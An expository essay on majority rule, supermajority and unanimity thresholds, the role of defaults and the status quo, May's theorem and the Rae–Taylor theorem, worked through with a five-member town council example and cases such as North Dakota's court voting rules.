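# Majority Rule, Unanimity and the Privilege of the Status Quo

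## Decision rules, defaults and vetoes

A decision rule is a procedure for turning a group's votes into one outcome that binds every member. Parliaments, juries, courts, company boards and homeowners' associations each have one. Under simple majority rule, the option with more votes wins. Under unanimity rule, a proposal passes only if every member agrees. People have argued about which rule is fairer since at least John Locke, and much of the argument is about what happens when the group fails to agree.

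A full description of any collective decision specifies the members who vote, the options they vote on, the default and the threshold. The default, which some of the literature calls the reversion point, is the outcome that holds if the group reaches no decision. The threshold is the share or number of votes a proposal needs to replace the default.

### A council of five

Suppose a small town has a council of five members: A, B, C, D and E. Cars may drive through the market square, and A proposes closing it to traffic. If the council does not decide, the square stays open. With all five members voting, the result depends on the threshold:

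| Votes for closing | Simple majority (3 of 5) | Four-fifths rule (4 of 5) | Unanimity (5 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Closed | Open | Open |
| 4 | Closed | Closed | Open |
| 5 | Closed | Closed | Closed |

The four-fifths rule is a supermajority rule: a proposal needs more than half the votes by a set margin, and otherwise the default stands.

The same table shows that stopping the closure takes three members under simple majority, two under the four-fifths rule and one under unanimity. In general, if a group has *n* members and a proposal needs *k* of their votes, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 members to stop it. A group of exactly that size is called a blocking minority, although under simple majority rule it can be a majority, as three of five is here.

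A minority can block a change without organizing, or its members even knowing about each other. The Equal Rights Amendment to the United States Constitution needed ratification by 38 of the 50 states, so 13 could block it. When the deadline passed in June 1982, 35 had ratified. By Schwartzberg's count in *Counting the Many*, seven votes across the senates of Nevada, North Carolina and Florida decided the outcome.

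A voting rule also has to specify what its threshold is a share of. Say A and B vote to close the square, C votes against, and D and E stay at home. Two votes are a majority of the three cast but not of the five-member council. The legal scholar Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, calls rules that count the whole membership "absolute" and points out that under them every absent or abstaining member in effect votes no. The choice of base can matter more than the fraction. In a body of 100 where only the minimum quorum of 51 turns up and votes, moving from a majority to two thirds of the votes cast raises the number needed from 26 to 34. Keeping the majority requirement but counting all 100 members raises it to 51.

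One of Vermeule's historical examples is the Senate vote on the Twelfth Amendment, with 22 senators for, ten against and two not recorded. That is more than two thirds of the votes and less than two thirds of the Senate. (The amendment has been part of the Constitution since 1804.)

Simple majority rule also needs a default for ties. If E stays away and the other four split evenly, neither side wins. Assemblies commonly treat a tied motion as lost, so the square stays open.

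### Status quo, default and baseline

Strictly speaking, a high voting threshold protects the default, which is the outcome if a proposal fails. Writers on voting often say it protects the status quo, the arrangement in force now, and the two often coincide. They did in British Columbia in 2005, when voters considered a new electoral system that a citizens' assembly of 160 people had spent months designing. The government required the proposal to win 60 percent of the vote across the province and a majority in 60 percent of the districts. It won 77 of the 79 districts but, as Schwartzberg reports, only 57.7 percent of the vote, so the province kept the system it had.

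Suppose the square also hosts a Saturday market, under a permit that lapses on December 31 unless the council renews it. The market is the status quo, but the default is that it ends. Under the four-fifths rule, renewal takes four votes, so two members can end the market by voting no. Legislators create the same situation when they attach a sunset clause to a law, which ends the law on a set date unless they renew it.

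In 2024, a North Dakota judge struck down the state's near-total abortion ban, and the state supreme court refused to reinstate it during the appeal, as Steurer reported in *North Dakota Supreme Court denies state’s request to reinstate abortion ban*. The status quo was therefore that the ban was not in force. When the supreme court decided the appeal in November 2025, three of its five justices found the ban unconstitutional, but the state constitution requires four to strike down a law. The split automatically reversed the lower court's ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *North Dakota’s Abortion Ban Survives Trip to State’s Top Court* (2025), and abortion became illegal again, as AP reported in *Abortion banned again in North Dakota* (2025). The status quo ended even though a majority had voted in a way that would have preserved it, because the default was the statute.

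In *Five to Four*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2014) mentions North Dakota's rule and a similar one in Nebraska, where five of seven judges must concur. He regards such rules as a sort of presumption in favor of legislation. In this report's terms, they make the enacted law the default, regardless of what is in force when the judges vote.

The baseline is the situation against which people measure gains, losses or coercion. It is distinct from the status quo and the default, though either can serve as one. Suppose a market stallholder's permit expires at the end of December. If the baseline is the status quo, refusing to renew the permit takes away her livelihood. If the baseline is the default, under which the permit lapses, she has no claim to a stall in January and renewal is a favor. The council's vote is the same in both cases, but the choice of baseline can change who seems to have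 wronged whom.

They also suggest different answers about who should pay whom. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) discuss a factory whose smoke damages nearby property. They argue that everyone could agree to a scheme that taxes the owners of the damaged property and compensates the factory's owners for the cost of installing a device to reduce the smoke. Compensation offered in return for agreeing to a proposal is called a side payment. In this example the property owners pay the factory's owners, because the smoke continues if nobody agrees. If the factory had needed every neighbor's permission to operate, its owners would have paid the neighbors instead. Either bargain leaves all parties better off than they were at its own starting point.

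Vanberg (2004), in *The Status Quo in Contractarian-Constitutionalist Perspective*, distinguishes between the status quo as the point where any reform has to start and the moral evaluation of it. It is close to a truism that reform starts from where people are, but it does not follow that their current position is the right baseline for calculating what they owe each other.

### Blocking and imposing

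Someone who can stop the council from acting does not seem to run it. Suppose the town receives a grant, which stays in the bank unless the council agrees how to spend it. Three members want a fountain and two want a bandstand. Under the four-fifths rule, the two can stop the fountain but cannot get their bandstand. They have the power to block, which means keeping a proposal from taking effect, but they lack the power to impose, which means putting a particular outcome in place for everybody.

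Defenders of unanimity put weight on the difference between blocking a decision and imposing one. A jury that needs all twelve votes to reach a verdict is plainly different from one on which any single juror could convict. They would be the same if blocking were the same as imposing. A lone holdout on the first jury can prevent a conviction but cannot secure an acquittal, so the result is a hung jury.

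The hung jury and the unspent grant in these examples are third outcomes, distinct from what either side wanted. The question of cars, at least as A framed it, has only two possible outcomes, since the square is either open or closed, so blocking one brings about the other. Suppose the council needs unanimity and E, who drives through the square every morning, votes against closing it. The square stays open, just as it would if the town had made E sole ruler of the square.

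Courts reviewing laws are in this position, since a law is either in force or not. In an earlier North Dakota case, three of the five justices held that a law restricting medication abortions violated the US Constitution, but the law stood because three votes were not enough to strike it down. The ABA Journal headline *Why two votes beats three on North Dakota Supreme Court* fairly describes the mechanism.

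Even with only two possible outcomes, E can use her veto to keep the square open, but she could not use it to close the square if she were the only member who wanted that. Every member holds the same veto, but it has value only to those who prefer the default to the proposal. For the same reason, the four-fifths rule leaves the square open whether the vote is three to two for closing or three to two against. The rule therefore lacks neutrality, the property of treating the options alike.

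Much therefore depends on how often real choices have only two possible outcomes. Defenders of consent think this is rare. The council could, for example, close the square on weekends only, or the other four could offer E a parking space nearby in exchange for her vote. The political scientist Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, thinks such possibilities change less than they appear to. A weekend closure is another alternative, and adopting it excludes the rest. However many options there are, the town ends up with one of them, and doing nothing is an option too. Rae quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who write that government inaction "is as much a choice of policy as government action".

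Rae seems right that a compromise does not abolish the default, but it does change the value of the veto. Once a weekend closure is an option, E can no longer be sure of doing best by refusing everything, and the other four have something to bargain with. Their position is still weak, because E gets what she originally wanted if the talks fail, so only she can wait.

### Protection or imposition

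Unanimity is the strictest of the consent rules, which require all, or nearly all, of those affected by a change to agree to it. Those affected may include people who have no vote. If five councillors vote unanimously to close a town square, for example, the shopkeepers around it, who have no seat on the council, have not consented.

Defenders of unanimity see it as protection against imposition. Buchanan and Tullock start from the economic idea of an external cost, a cost that some people's actions impose on others without compensation, such as smoke from a factory. They argue that voting also imposes such costs, because under majority rule the minority are "forced to accede to actions which they cannot prevent". Any threshold short of unanimity leaves each person with some chance of ending up in that minority. But agreement takes time and haggling, so they do not conclude that groups should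 decide everything unanimously. They expect a sensible person to accept a lower threshold wherever the haggling would be worse than the occasional defeat.

Critics argue that the same veto lets whoever likes the default impose it on everyone else. When members disagree and some arrangement has to hold, somebody will live under one they reject, so Rae concludes that a universal right of consent is logically impossible. On this view, unanimity coerces the people who want change, even if they are four out of five. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, find two complaints in this criticism. The first is that the rule treats the options unequally, because the existing arrangement needs fewer supporters than any replacement. The second is that it treats people unequally, because those who favor the existing arrangement get excessive power over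 the rest. Munger and Vanberg take the challenge seriously, but argue that anyone who calls the existing arrangement illegitimate needs a standard to judge it by, and they think supplying one is as hard as answering the critics. They trace the special place of the status quo in Buchanan's thought to his doubt that any standard of legitimacy independent of agreement was possible.

Both sides have a real concern. In May 2008 California's supreme court held that the state constitution permitted same-sex marriage. In November, as Schwartzberg recounts, 52.3 percent of voters approved an amendment taking that right away. A 60 percent threshold would have preserved the right, but only because the court had already made it the default. If same-sex couples had needed an amendment to gain the right, the same threshold would have made that harder.

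## May's theorem and the equal treatment of options

The best-known formal argument for simple majority rule is a short theorem about equal treatment. The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when there are two options, simple majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions:

- Decisiveness: every possible combination of votes produces exactly one result, which may be a tie.
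- Anonymity: the result depends on how many people vote each way and not on who they are.
- Neutrality: the rule treats the options alike, so that reversing every vote reverses the result.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or winning and one voter moves toward it, that option wins.

In symbols, 1 is a vote to close the market square, −1 is a vote to keep it open and 0 is an abstention. A voting rule is a function *f* that turns a list of votes (*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) into 1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. Anonymity means that reordering the list does not change the result, and neutrality means that *f*(−*d*₁, …, −*d*ₙ) = −*f*(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ). By May's theorem, the result must have the same sign as the sum of the votes. Many later versions leave out decisiveness because a function is decisive by definition, as Li explains in *Formalizing May's Theorem* (2022). Li also wrote a proof of the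 theorem that the software Coq has checked.

### The proof

Suppose A and B vote to close the square, C and D vote against, and E abstains. With equal votes on each side, the result has to be a tie.

To see why, suppose a rule closes the square on these votes. If everyone who voted switches sides, C and D are for closing, A and B are against, and E still abstains. By neutrality the result reverses too, so the square stays open. But there are still two votes for, two against and one abstention, so by anonymity the result is the same as before and the square closes, which is a contradiction. A rule that keeps the square open on the original votes leads to the same contradiction, so the result must be a tie.

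Next, E votes for closing. Closing was tied and one voter has moved toward it, so by positive responsiveness it wins, three to two.

The same reasoning covers every other vote. Suppose closing leads by *m* votes. If *m* of its supporters abstained instead, the sides would be equal and the result would be a tie. When their votes are restored one at a time, the first breaks the tie in favor of closing, and the rest keep it ahead. If more members oppose closing than support it, neutrality implies that closing loses. Simple majority rule is easily shown to meet all four conditions, which completes the proof.

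A tie is awkward for a real council, which must either let cars through the square or keep them out. Assemblies commonly treat a tied motion as lost, which is a small breach of neutrality. A two-to-two vote keeps the square open to cars, and would still do so if every member switched sides. Tossing a coin would treat the options equally, but the same votes could then produce different results, so the rule would no longer be decisive in May's sense.

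### Rules that break one condition

Any other rule for choosing between two options violates at least one of the conditions. Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, gives an example for each, which shows that none of the four follows from the other three. Three of the examples have close equivalents on the council:

| Rule | Original vote | Changed vote | Condition violated |
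|---|---|---|---|
| A's vote counts twice | A and B for, C and D against: closed | A and C swap votes: open | Anonymity |
| Closing needs two thirds, otherwise the square stays open | 3 for, 2 against: open | Every vote reversed: open | Neutrality |
| Either result needs four votes, otherwise it is a tie | 2 for, 2 against: tie | E joins those in favor: tie | Positive responsiveness |

Giving A two votes is a crude breach of anonymity, but breaches also occur on a large scale. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008) note in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* that the Electoral College, which elects the US president, gives voters in large and small states different amounts of power.

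The two-thirds rule violates neutrality in the same way as the four-fifths rule. Three of the five members make up only 60 percent of the vote, so the square stays open whichever side they are on.

The last rule in the table, a symmetrical supermajority, does treat the options alike. A jury that must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit works the same way. It is hung at six to six, and still hung if five jurors change sides to make it eleven to one.

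Majority rule is one of several rules that satisfy anonymity and neutrality, the two conditions about equal treatment. Others include a rule under which the option with *fewer* votes wins and a rule that always declares a tie. Positive responsiveness excludes these two rules, and Krukowski (2023), in *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates*, notes that people sometimes consider this condition too strong.

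Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, show that two weaker-sounding requirements can be substituted in May's theorem: extra support never hurts an option, and there is no tie unless the votes are equal. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, find that, among the anonymous and neutral rules that meet the first requirement, majority rule declares the fewest ties.

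However, a defender of consent may not want fewer ties. If a vote of 51 to 49 is too close to justify binding the 49, then a tie is the right result. But the group still has to live under some arrangement in the meantime.

### From options to people

In an election, the options are people, and a challenger who needed two thirds of the vote to unseat an incumbent could fairly complain. Dasgupta and Maskin think neutrality is hard to dispute in elections, but that a country voting on constitutional amendments might want to give the status quo special treatment. A square full of cars has no interests, so making it easier or harder to keep doesn't wrong it. If neutrality matters in the council's vote, it must be because of what it does for the voters.

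Goodin and List cite two political theorists who make this connection. According to Charles Beitz, anonymity and neutrality together express the idea that a fair method "should treat each person's preference equally". Bruce Ackerman's principle is that each citizen's opinion is at least as good as any other's.

Some arithmetic shows why one might think so. Under the two-thirds rule, a proposal passes if it has at least twice as many votes for it as against it. Except in exact ties, this is the same as counting each vote against the change twice and then applying simple majority. Suppose A, B and C want the square closed and D and E do not. The closure then loses by four to three. D and E have two votes each because of what they want, whereas A has two votes under the weighted rule in the table because of who A is. On this view, treating the options unequally amounts to treating the people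 who favor them unequally, an objection Rae makes to unanimity in particular.

One answer is that anyone, including A, can have the extra vote by voting against the closure, which is why the two-thirds rule still satisfies anonymity. But this is little help to A, who wants the square closed.

In any single vote the inequality seems real. Whether it makes the whole system unfair depends partly on whether the same people favour the default each time. If E likes the current traffic rules but wants changes to parking, licensing and the park, a two-thirds rule helps her once and hinders her three times. If she likes everything as it is, the rule helps her every time.

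It also depends on what people are doing when they vote. In a criminal trial, as Goodin and List point out, most people want a presumption of innocence that is hard to overcome. Suppose a conviction takes ten votes out of twelve, and only nine jurors vote for it. Those nine have not suffered an injustice, because jurors are supposed to judge the evidence, not advance their own interests. The rule treats guilt and innocence differently to protect the defendant. The case is different for a councillor who drives through the square every morning and for the residents who breathe the exhaust, because their own interests are at stake.

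The legal scholar Michael Rappaport accepts that supermajority rules violate neutrality but argues that this shows only that they need a justification. In Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, he considers a rule that new spending needs three fifths of the vote, which privileges the decision not to spend. He thinks this privilege is justified because special interests tend to favor spending laws disproportionately, and the higher threshold offsets their influence. In his view, democracy has to be justified by its results, and a "contestable and abstract notion of equality" is not reason enough to use a worse system.

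Rappaport is right that May proved only which rule satisfies the conditions, not that the conditions outweigh everything else. He concedes in his reply that the burden of proof is on whoever wants unequal thresholds, and that burden may be heavier than he suggests. Goodin and List say that such a rule needs one justification for the bias and another for its size. The point about special interests, if correct, is a reason to make spending harder to pass, but not obviously a reason to require 60 percent rather than 55 or 70.

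He also compares supermajority rules to the hurdles that people prone to overeating put between themselves and food. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a dieter both bears the burden of the restriction and gets the benefit. On a council, some members want to spend and others do not, and the dispute is over whether it is fair to favor one group over the other.

The case for neutrality is much stronger when nobody can give a reason to favor one side. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Goodin and List quote, thought that a group with no grounds for a presumption either way must "surely abide by a simple majority".

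### Three or more options

May's theorem applies only to choices between two options. Return to the town's grant, and suppose a playground joins the fountain and the bandstand as a possible use for it. The members rank the three projects as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Fountain | Bandstand | Playground |
| C and D | Bandstand | Playground | Fountain |
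| E | Playground | Fountain | Bandstand |

The fountain beats the bandstand by three votes to two, the bandstand beats the playground by four to one, and the playground beats the fountain by three to two. Whatever the council picks, a majority would prefer something else. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Such a cycle has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other one head to head.

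May had suggested that choices among many options reduce to choices between pairs. In a passage Hansen quotes, the economist Kenneth Arrow objected that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it also prefers *x* to *z*. Arrow added that with more than two options, many methods satisfy all of May's conditions. His examples were plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, and methods that give options points according to their place in each voter's ranking.

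Cycles seem to be rare in large elections. According to Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, evidence from places where voters have long ranked candidates, such as Australia and Ireland, suggests that a Condorcet winner nearly always exists. One likely reason is that voters often place candidates on a line from left to right and prefer those nearer to themselves. Opening the square all week, closing it at weekends and closing it altogether also have a natural order, and if nobody ranks the weekend closure last, these three options cannot form a cycle. A fountain, a bandstand and a playground have no such order.

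Even when there is a Condorcet winner, other methods may not choose it. Dasgupta and Maskin give an example with 100 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 47 | *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* |
| 49 | *y*, *z*, *x*, *w* |
| 4 | *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* |

Candidate *x* would beat each of the others head to head, but under plurality voting *y* wins with 49 first choices. If *w*, who has four supporters, withdraws, *x* wins with 51.

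Horan and colleagues exclude such reversals by also requiring that removing options the group did not choose must not change its choice. They then recover a version of May's theorem for cases where there is always a Condorcet winner and no voter is indifferent between options. In these cases, choosing the Condorcet winner is the only rule that satisfies the new condition along with anonymity, neutrality and an adapted form of positive responsiveness.

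The result can hardly be extended further. Suppose the rule must also cover cases where there is no Condorcet winner but changing one voter's ranking would produce one. The grant is such a case, since the fountain would beat both rivals if E moved it above the playground. Horan and colleagues prove that no rule then satisfies all the conditions if there are at least three voters and three options and voters may be indifferent.

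Other researchers have added different conditions to May's and arrived at different rules. *A conditional defense of plurality rule* (Goodin and List, 2006) shows that the result is plurality voting if each voter may name only one option. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) requires, among other conditions, that a new voter who ranks an option first never cause it to lose. For three options, these conditions lead to the Minimax rule, which chooses the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, though they do not settle ties. Minimax would eliminate the playground, which lost by four to one, and leave the fountain and the bandstand tied. With more than two options, the case for any particular rule depends on premises that May's theorem does not include.

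### Robustness with and without neutrality

Since no method works for every possible set of rankings, Dasgupta and Maskin ask which one works most often. They say that a voting rule works well if it has five properties:

- It never chooses an option when everybody prefers another available one.
- It is anonymous.
- It is neutral.
- Dropping a losing option does not change the winner.
- It produces a single winner, except in rare cases such as exact ties.

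No rule has all five properties for every possible range of voters' rankings, a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem. But if any rule works well for some range of rankings, majority rule does too. And for essentially any other rule, there is a range where majority rule works well and the other rule does not. In this sense majority rule is the most robust. In their 2020 paper, Dasgupta and Maskin add the requirement that voters never gain by misrepresenting their preferences, and find that wherever any rule meets all the requirements, majority rule is the only one that does.

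These results depend on neutrality. The earlier paper *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1998) replaces neutrality with a weaker condition: the group's choice between two options must depend only on how voters rank those two. It also requires the rule to break exact ties consistently. The most robust rule is then unanimity with an order of precedence. The group lists the options in some order and starts with the first as the status quo. It then goes down the list, comparing the current status quo with the next option and switching only if everyone prefers the new one.

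This is the privilege of the status quo in its purest form, and strikingly, it comes from the same kind of theorem as majority rule. But robustness here means consistency, not fairness. When the five members vote on the grant, whichever project heads the list wins, because at least one member objects to each switch. If the playground heads the list, it wins even though four of the five prefer the bandstand.

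The two theorems also use different standards of success. Suppose only C, D and E sit on the council, and the order is fountain, bandstand, playground. Under unanimity, the fountain beats the bandstand because E objects to the switch, and the bandstand beats the playground because C and D object. Yet all three prefer the playground to the fountain, so unanimity also produces a cycle. Simple majority produces no cycle here and would choose the bandstand.

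With these two rankings, majority rule is inconsistent only if the voters split exactly evenly between them. Dasgupta and Maskin disregard these ties in their theorem on majority rule but count them as failures in their theorem on unanimity. Part of unanimity's advantage therefore comes from this stricter standard rather than from giving up neutrality.

The theorem also does not supply the order of precedence, so a council that adopted the rule would still need a reason for putting one option first.

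## The Rae–Taylor theorem and voters who do not know their future positions

Another argument for simple majority rule starts from self-interest instead of equal treatment. Suppose a newcomer is about to take one of the five seats on the council. She knows that many proposals will come up, but not what they will be or which side she will take. She wants the outcome to match her vote as often as possible. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked which rule she should choose, and the answer is simple majority rule.

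A committee of *n* members can require any number of votes *k* from 1 to *n* to adopt a policy. If *k* = 1, any member can adopt a policy alone, and if *k* = *n*, everyone must agree. The newcomer is disappointed when she votes for a proposal that fails or against one that passes. Rae treats these outcomes as equally bad and looks for the threshold that minimizes the chance that either happens.

In Buchanan and Tullock's approach, external costs vanish under unanimity, but Rae also counts it as a loss when someone wants a change and cannot get it. Rae notes, however, that Buchanan and Tullock suspected simple majority would tend to have the lowest costs in circumstances like the ones he considers.

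### The proof

Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that Rae's answer is right if future preferences are unknown and members vote independently. A shorter proof considers each possible division of the votes separately. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, give a general version.

Suppose three members want to close the square and two want to keep it open. Closing it satisfies three people and keeping it open satisfies two, so no rule can satisfy more than three. However the members divide, the most people any rule can satisfy is the number on the larger side, and simple majority always satisfies that many.

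If the newcomer is equally likely to be any of the five members, her chance of getting her way in a three-to-two vote is three fifths when the larger side wins and two fifths when it loses. Simple majority gives her at least as good a chance as any other rule in every division, so it also gives her at least as good a chance overall, however likely each division is.

With five members, there are 32 combinations of yes and no votes. The table shows how many members get their way in each split of the vote. The last row gives a typical member's chance of getting her way if each member is equally likely to vote yes or no.

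| Votes for | Combinations | Satisfied, 3 of 5 rule | Satisfied, 4 of 5 rule | Satisfied, 5 of 5 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of getting one's way | | 68.75% | 62.5% | 53.125% |

The rules differ only when three or four members vote for a proposal. Thresholds below a majority do worse than majority rule because they let a few supporters defeat a larger number of opponents.

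Straffin (1977), in *Majority rule and general decision rules*, extended the result from thresholds to all decision rules, including those that give some members more power than others. When the number of members is odd, simple majority is the only rule that does best. When the number is even, votes can tie, but how the group breaks ties doesn't change how often members get their way on average, because half of them get their way whichever side wins.

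### The chance of being decisive

The same percentages follow from the formula ½ + ½*d*, which gives a member's chance of getting her way when *d* is her chance of being decisive. She is decisive if the other votes are split so that hers settles the result, and she is then certain to get her way. Otherwise the result is already fixed, and she agrees with it half the time because she is equally likely to vote yes or no regardless of how the others vote. Her chance of getting her way is therefore *d* + ½(1 − *d*), which equals ½ + ½*d*.

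When a proposal needs *k* votes, she is decisive if exactly *k* − 1 of the other four voters support it. Of the 16 possible combinations of their votes, six have two in favor, four have three, and one has all four. Her chance of being decisive is therefore 6/16 under simple majority, 4/16 under the four-fifths rule and 1/16 under unanimity.

Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, use an equivalent formula, ½(*q*⁺ − *q*⁻ + 1), where *q*⁺ is the chance that the proposal passes if she votes for it and *q*⁻ is the chance that it passes if she votes against it. Under simple majority, *q*⁺ is 11/16 and *q*⁻ is 5/16, and the difference between them is her chance of being decisive.

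In a large group of this kind, a member's vote is rarely decisive. With 101 members, each has about a 54 percent chance of getting her way under simple majority, and barely more than 50 percent under a two-thirds rule. But the gap can be large if opinion leans one way. An earlier version of *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui 2017) considers a very large group whose members each support a proposal with a probability between one half and two thirds. If the probability is 60 percent, a two-thirds rule almost always rejects the proposal, so each member gets her way only about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent under simple majority.

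### Blocked change and unwanted change

Rae's assumption that the two kinds of disappointment are equally bad does a lot of work. For the five-member council with evenly balanced votes, their chances are as follows:

| Rule | Wants a change that fails | Opposes a change that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5/32 | 5/32 |
| 4 of 5 | 11/32 | 1/32 |
| 5 of 5 | 15/32 | 0 |

Unanimity eliminates unwanted change but makes blocked change three times as common as under simple majority. Someone who thinks unwanted change is more than one and a half times as bad as blocked change should prefer the four-fifths rule to simple majority. If she thinks it is more than four times as bad, she should choose unanimity. Rae points out that a conservative is likely to give unwanted change more weight. A keen reformer could use the same arithmetic to argue for letting two members, or even one, make changes.

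A defender of consent can therefore accept the theorem and still reject simple majority. But she needs a reason to think that having a change imposed on you is much worse than having to live with an arrangement you want to change. Pointing out that unanimity prevents imposition isn't enough, because the table already includes that.

### Proposals and alliances

The proof also compares the rules on a fixed list of proposals, but in practice A decides what to propose, and the threshold affects that decision. Under simple majority, A can draft a full closure that suits B and C and ignore the other two. Under unanimity, A might offer a weekend closure that everyone can accept, or might propose nothing. Counting how often outcomes match votes is a poor way to compare these results, because a weekend closure that passes five to nothing would count as satisfying everybody, even if three members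 would much rather have closed the square altogether.

Members may also form alliances. Rae considers three members of a committee of five who agree to settle each question among themselves by majority and then vote as a bloc. Each of them gets her way 75 percent of the time instead of 68.75 percent. The two outsiders lose all influence, so their chance of getting their way drops to 50 percent.

The extreme case is a permanent minority. Suppose A, B and C always vote one way and D and E the other, and each side is equally likely to be the one that wants change. Under simple majority, A, B and C win every time. Under unanimity nothing passes, so everyone gets her way half the time. A newcomer who does not know which seat she will take still has a better chance of getting her way under simple majority, 60 percent against 50. But she has a 60 percent chance of winning every vote and a 40 percent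 chance of losing every vote, so she could reasonably prefer unanimity, where she is sure of winning half.

Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, draw on earlier work that treats a permanent majority as more threatening than one whose membership changes from issue to issue. The theorem does not capture this difference because it depends only on how many people win each vote, not on whether they are the same people. Rae responds that factions can exploit others under other rules too, which is true but does not help D and E.

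### When the minority cares more

Rae also assumes that every issue matters equally to everyone, because he thinks differences in intensity are too hard to handle theoretically. Schmitz and Tröger let members care more about some proposals than others, without knowing in advance which ones. Simple majority remains the best rule for everyone if members' preferences are independent and each member is equally likely to prefer either option. The same is true if strong support from one member makes strong support from the others more likely. For instance, a military threat might make everyone keener on defense spending.

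Majority rule can stop being best if the people in the minority tend to be the ones who care most. Schmitz and Tröger construct an example with three members, and the probabilities here are added to make it concrete. For half of all proposals, each member has a 90 percent chance of losing 1 unit of well-being and a 10 percent chance of gaining 3. For the other half, each member has a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 unit and a 10 percent chance of losing 3.

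In nine out of ten two-to-one votes, the lone member has 3 units at stake and the others have 1 each, so siding with her is better by 1 unit in total. In the remaining tenth, she has 1 unit at stake and the others have 3 each, so siding with her is worse by 5. On average, siding with the lone member is better by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 units. Before anyone knows who will be in the minority, each member expects an equal share of this gain, so a rule that is better in total is better for all three.

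Tossing a coin whenever the vote is two to one therefore does better than simple majority. Unanimity does better by the same amount, because proposals with two supporters are as common as proposals with one. A rule that lets any single member impose a change does equally well, so the result does not specifically support unanimity. The gain comes from the majority not always winning, rather than from protecting the default.

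A rule that always sided with the lone member would do better still if people voted honestly. Schmitz and Tröger show that honest voting can be in everyone's interest under this rule, but only if they have the right beliefs about how others will vote, and they call the rule fragile. Under simple majority and unanimity, honest voting is in everyone's interest whatever they believe about how others will vote.

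### Weighting votes by what is at stake

If a council can tell who has more at stake, it can give those members more votes. Suppose closing the square would benefit A, B and C by 1 unit each and harm D by 1 unit and E by 5. If each member has as many votes as she has units at stake, the closure loses by six votes to three. The side with more votes also has more to gain in total, so the winning option always produces the greater total benefit.

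The economist Marc Fleurbaey extended the Rae–Taylor theorem to weighted majority rules, and Nakada and colleagues call the result the Rae–Taylor–Fleurbaey theorem. Under this theorem, a rule maximizes the weighted sum of members' chances of getting their way exactly when it is a weighted majority rule with the same weights. The proof is the same as before, except that the heavier side replaces the larger one.

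In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that power should be proportional to stakes in general. They define stakes as effects on people's interests, so people do not get extra votes for feeling strongly about an issue. They also allow benefits to the worst-off to count for more. If the council works out the weights separately for each pair of options, majority cycles cannot occur, because every option has a total and the one with the higher total always wins.

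Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a council that knew the stakes this precisely could still need to vote, because it may know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. Residents of the square clearly have more at stake in its traffic rules than people across town, but some may want quiet and others may want to park outside their homes. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) also study voting rules that use at least approximate information about the stakes. Their examples of minorities with a lot at stake include people who rely on wheelchair ramps and people who cannot afford private transportation.

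In large elections, turnout may produce some of this weighting automatically. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* proves that when voting is voluntary and takes some effort, simple majority maximizes total welfare and no supermajority rule does. A two-thirds rule produces the outcome that would be best if the favored side's preferences counted four times as much as the other side's.

Weighting votes by stakes violates May's condition of anonymity, but not neutrality. E's five votes count just as much if she changes her mind and supports the closure. Unequal stakes are therefore a reason to give some people more votes, not to make change harder. They support a higher threshold only if the people with most at stake tend to favor the default.

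### A voter who already likes the default

The assumption that the newcomer does not know her future position matters most for the dispute over unanimity. Suppose E knows that she will oppose every change the council considers, while the other four are still equally likely to vote either way. The table compares her chance of getting her way with that of someone in her seat who would support every change.

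| Rule | Always opposes change | Always supports change | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 68.75% | 68.75% | 68.75% |
| 4 of 5 | 93.75% | 31.25% | 62.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 6.25% | 53.125% |

The last column is the average of the other two. Someone who does not know whether she will support or oppose change faces both the good and the bad results of unanimity. E gets only the good ones, so the theorem gives her no selfish reason to choose simple majority.

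The theorem does show that the other voters together lose more than E gains. If the council moves from simple majority to unanimity, E's chance of getting her way rises by 31.25 percentage points. For each of the other four, the chance falls from 68.75 to 50 percent, a combined loss of 75 points. The theorem cannot settle whether E should care about this, because that is a moral question.

People may also not know their positions at first but learn them later. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) models a project that needs the support of two factions but will benefit one at the other's expense. The factions can wait to find out more before deciding. They can agree while the winner and loser are still unknown, so a council that wants everyone's consent to its voting rule may do best to ask early.

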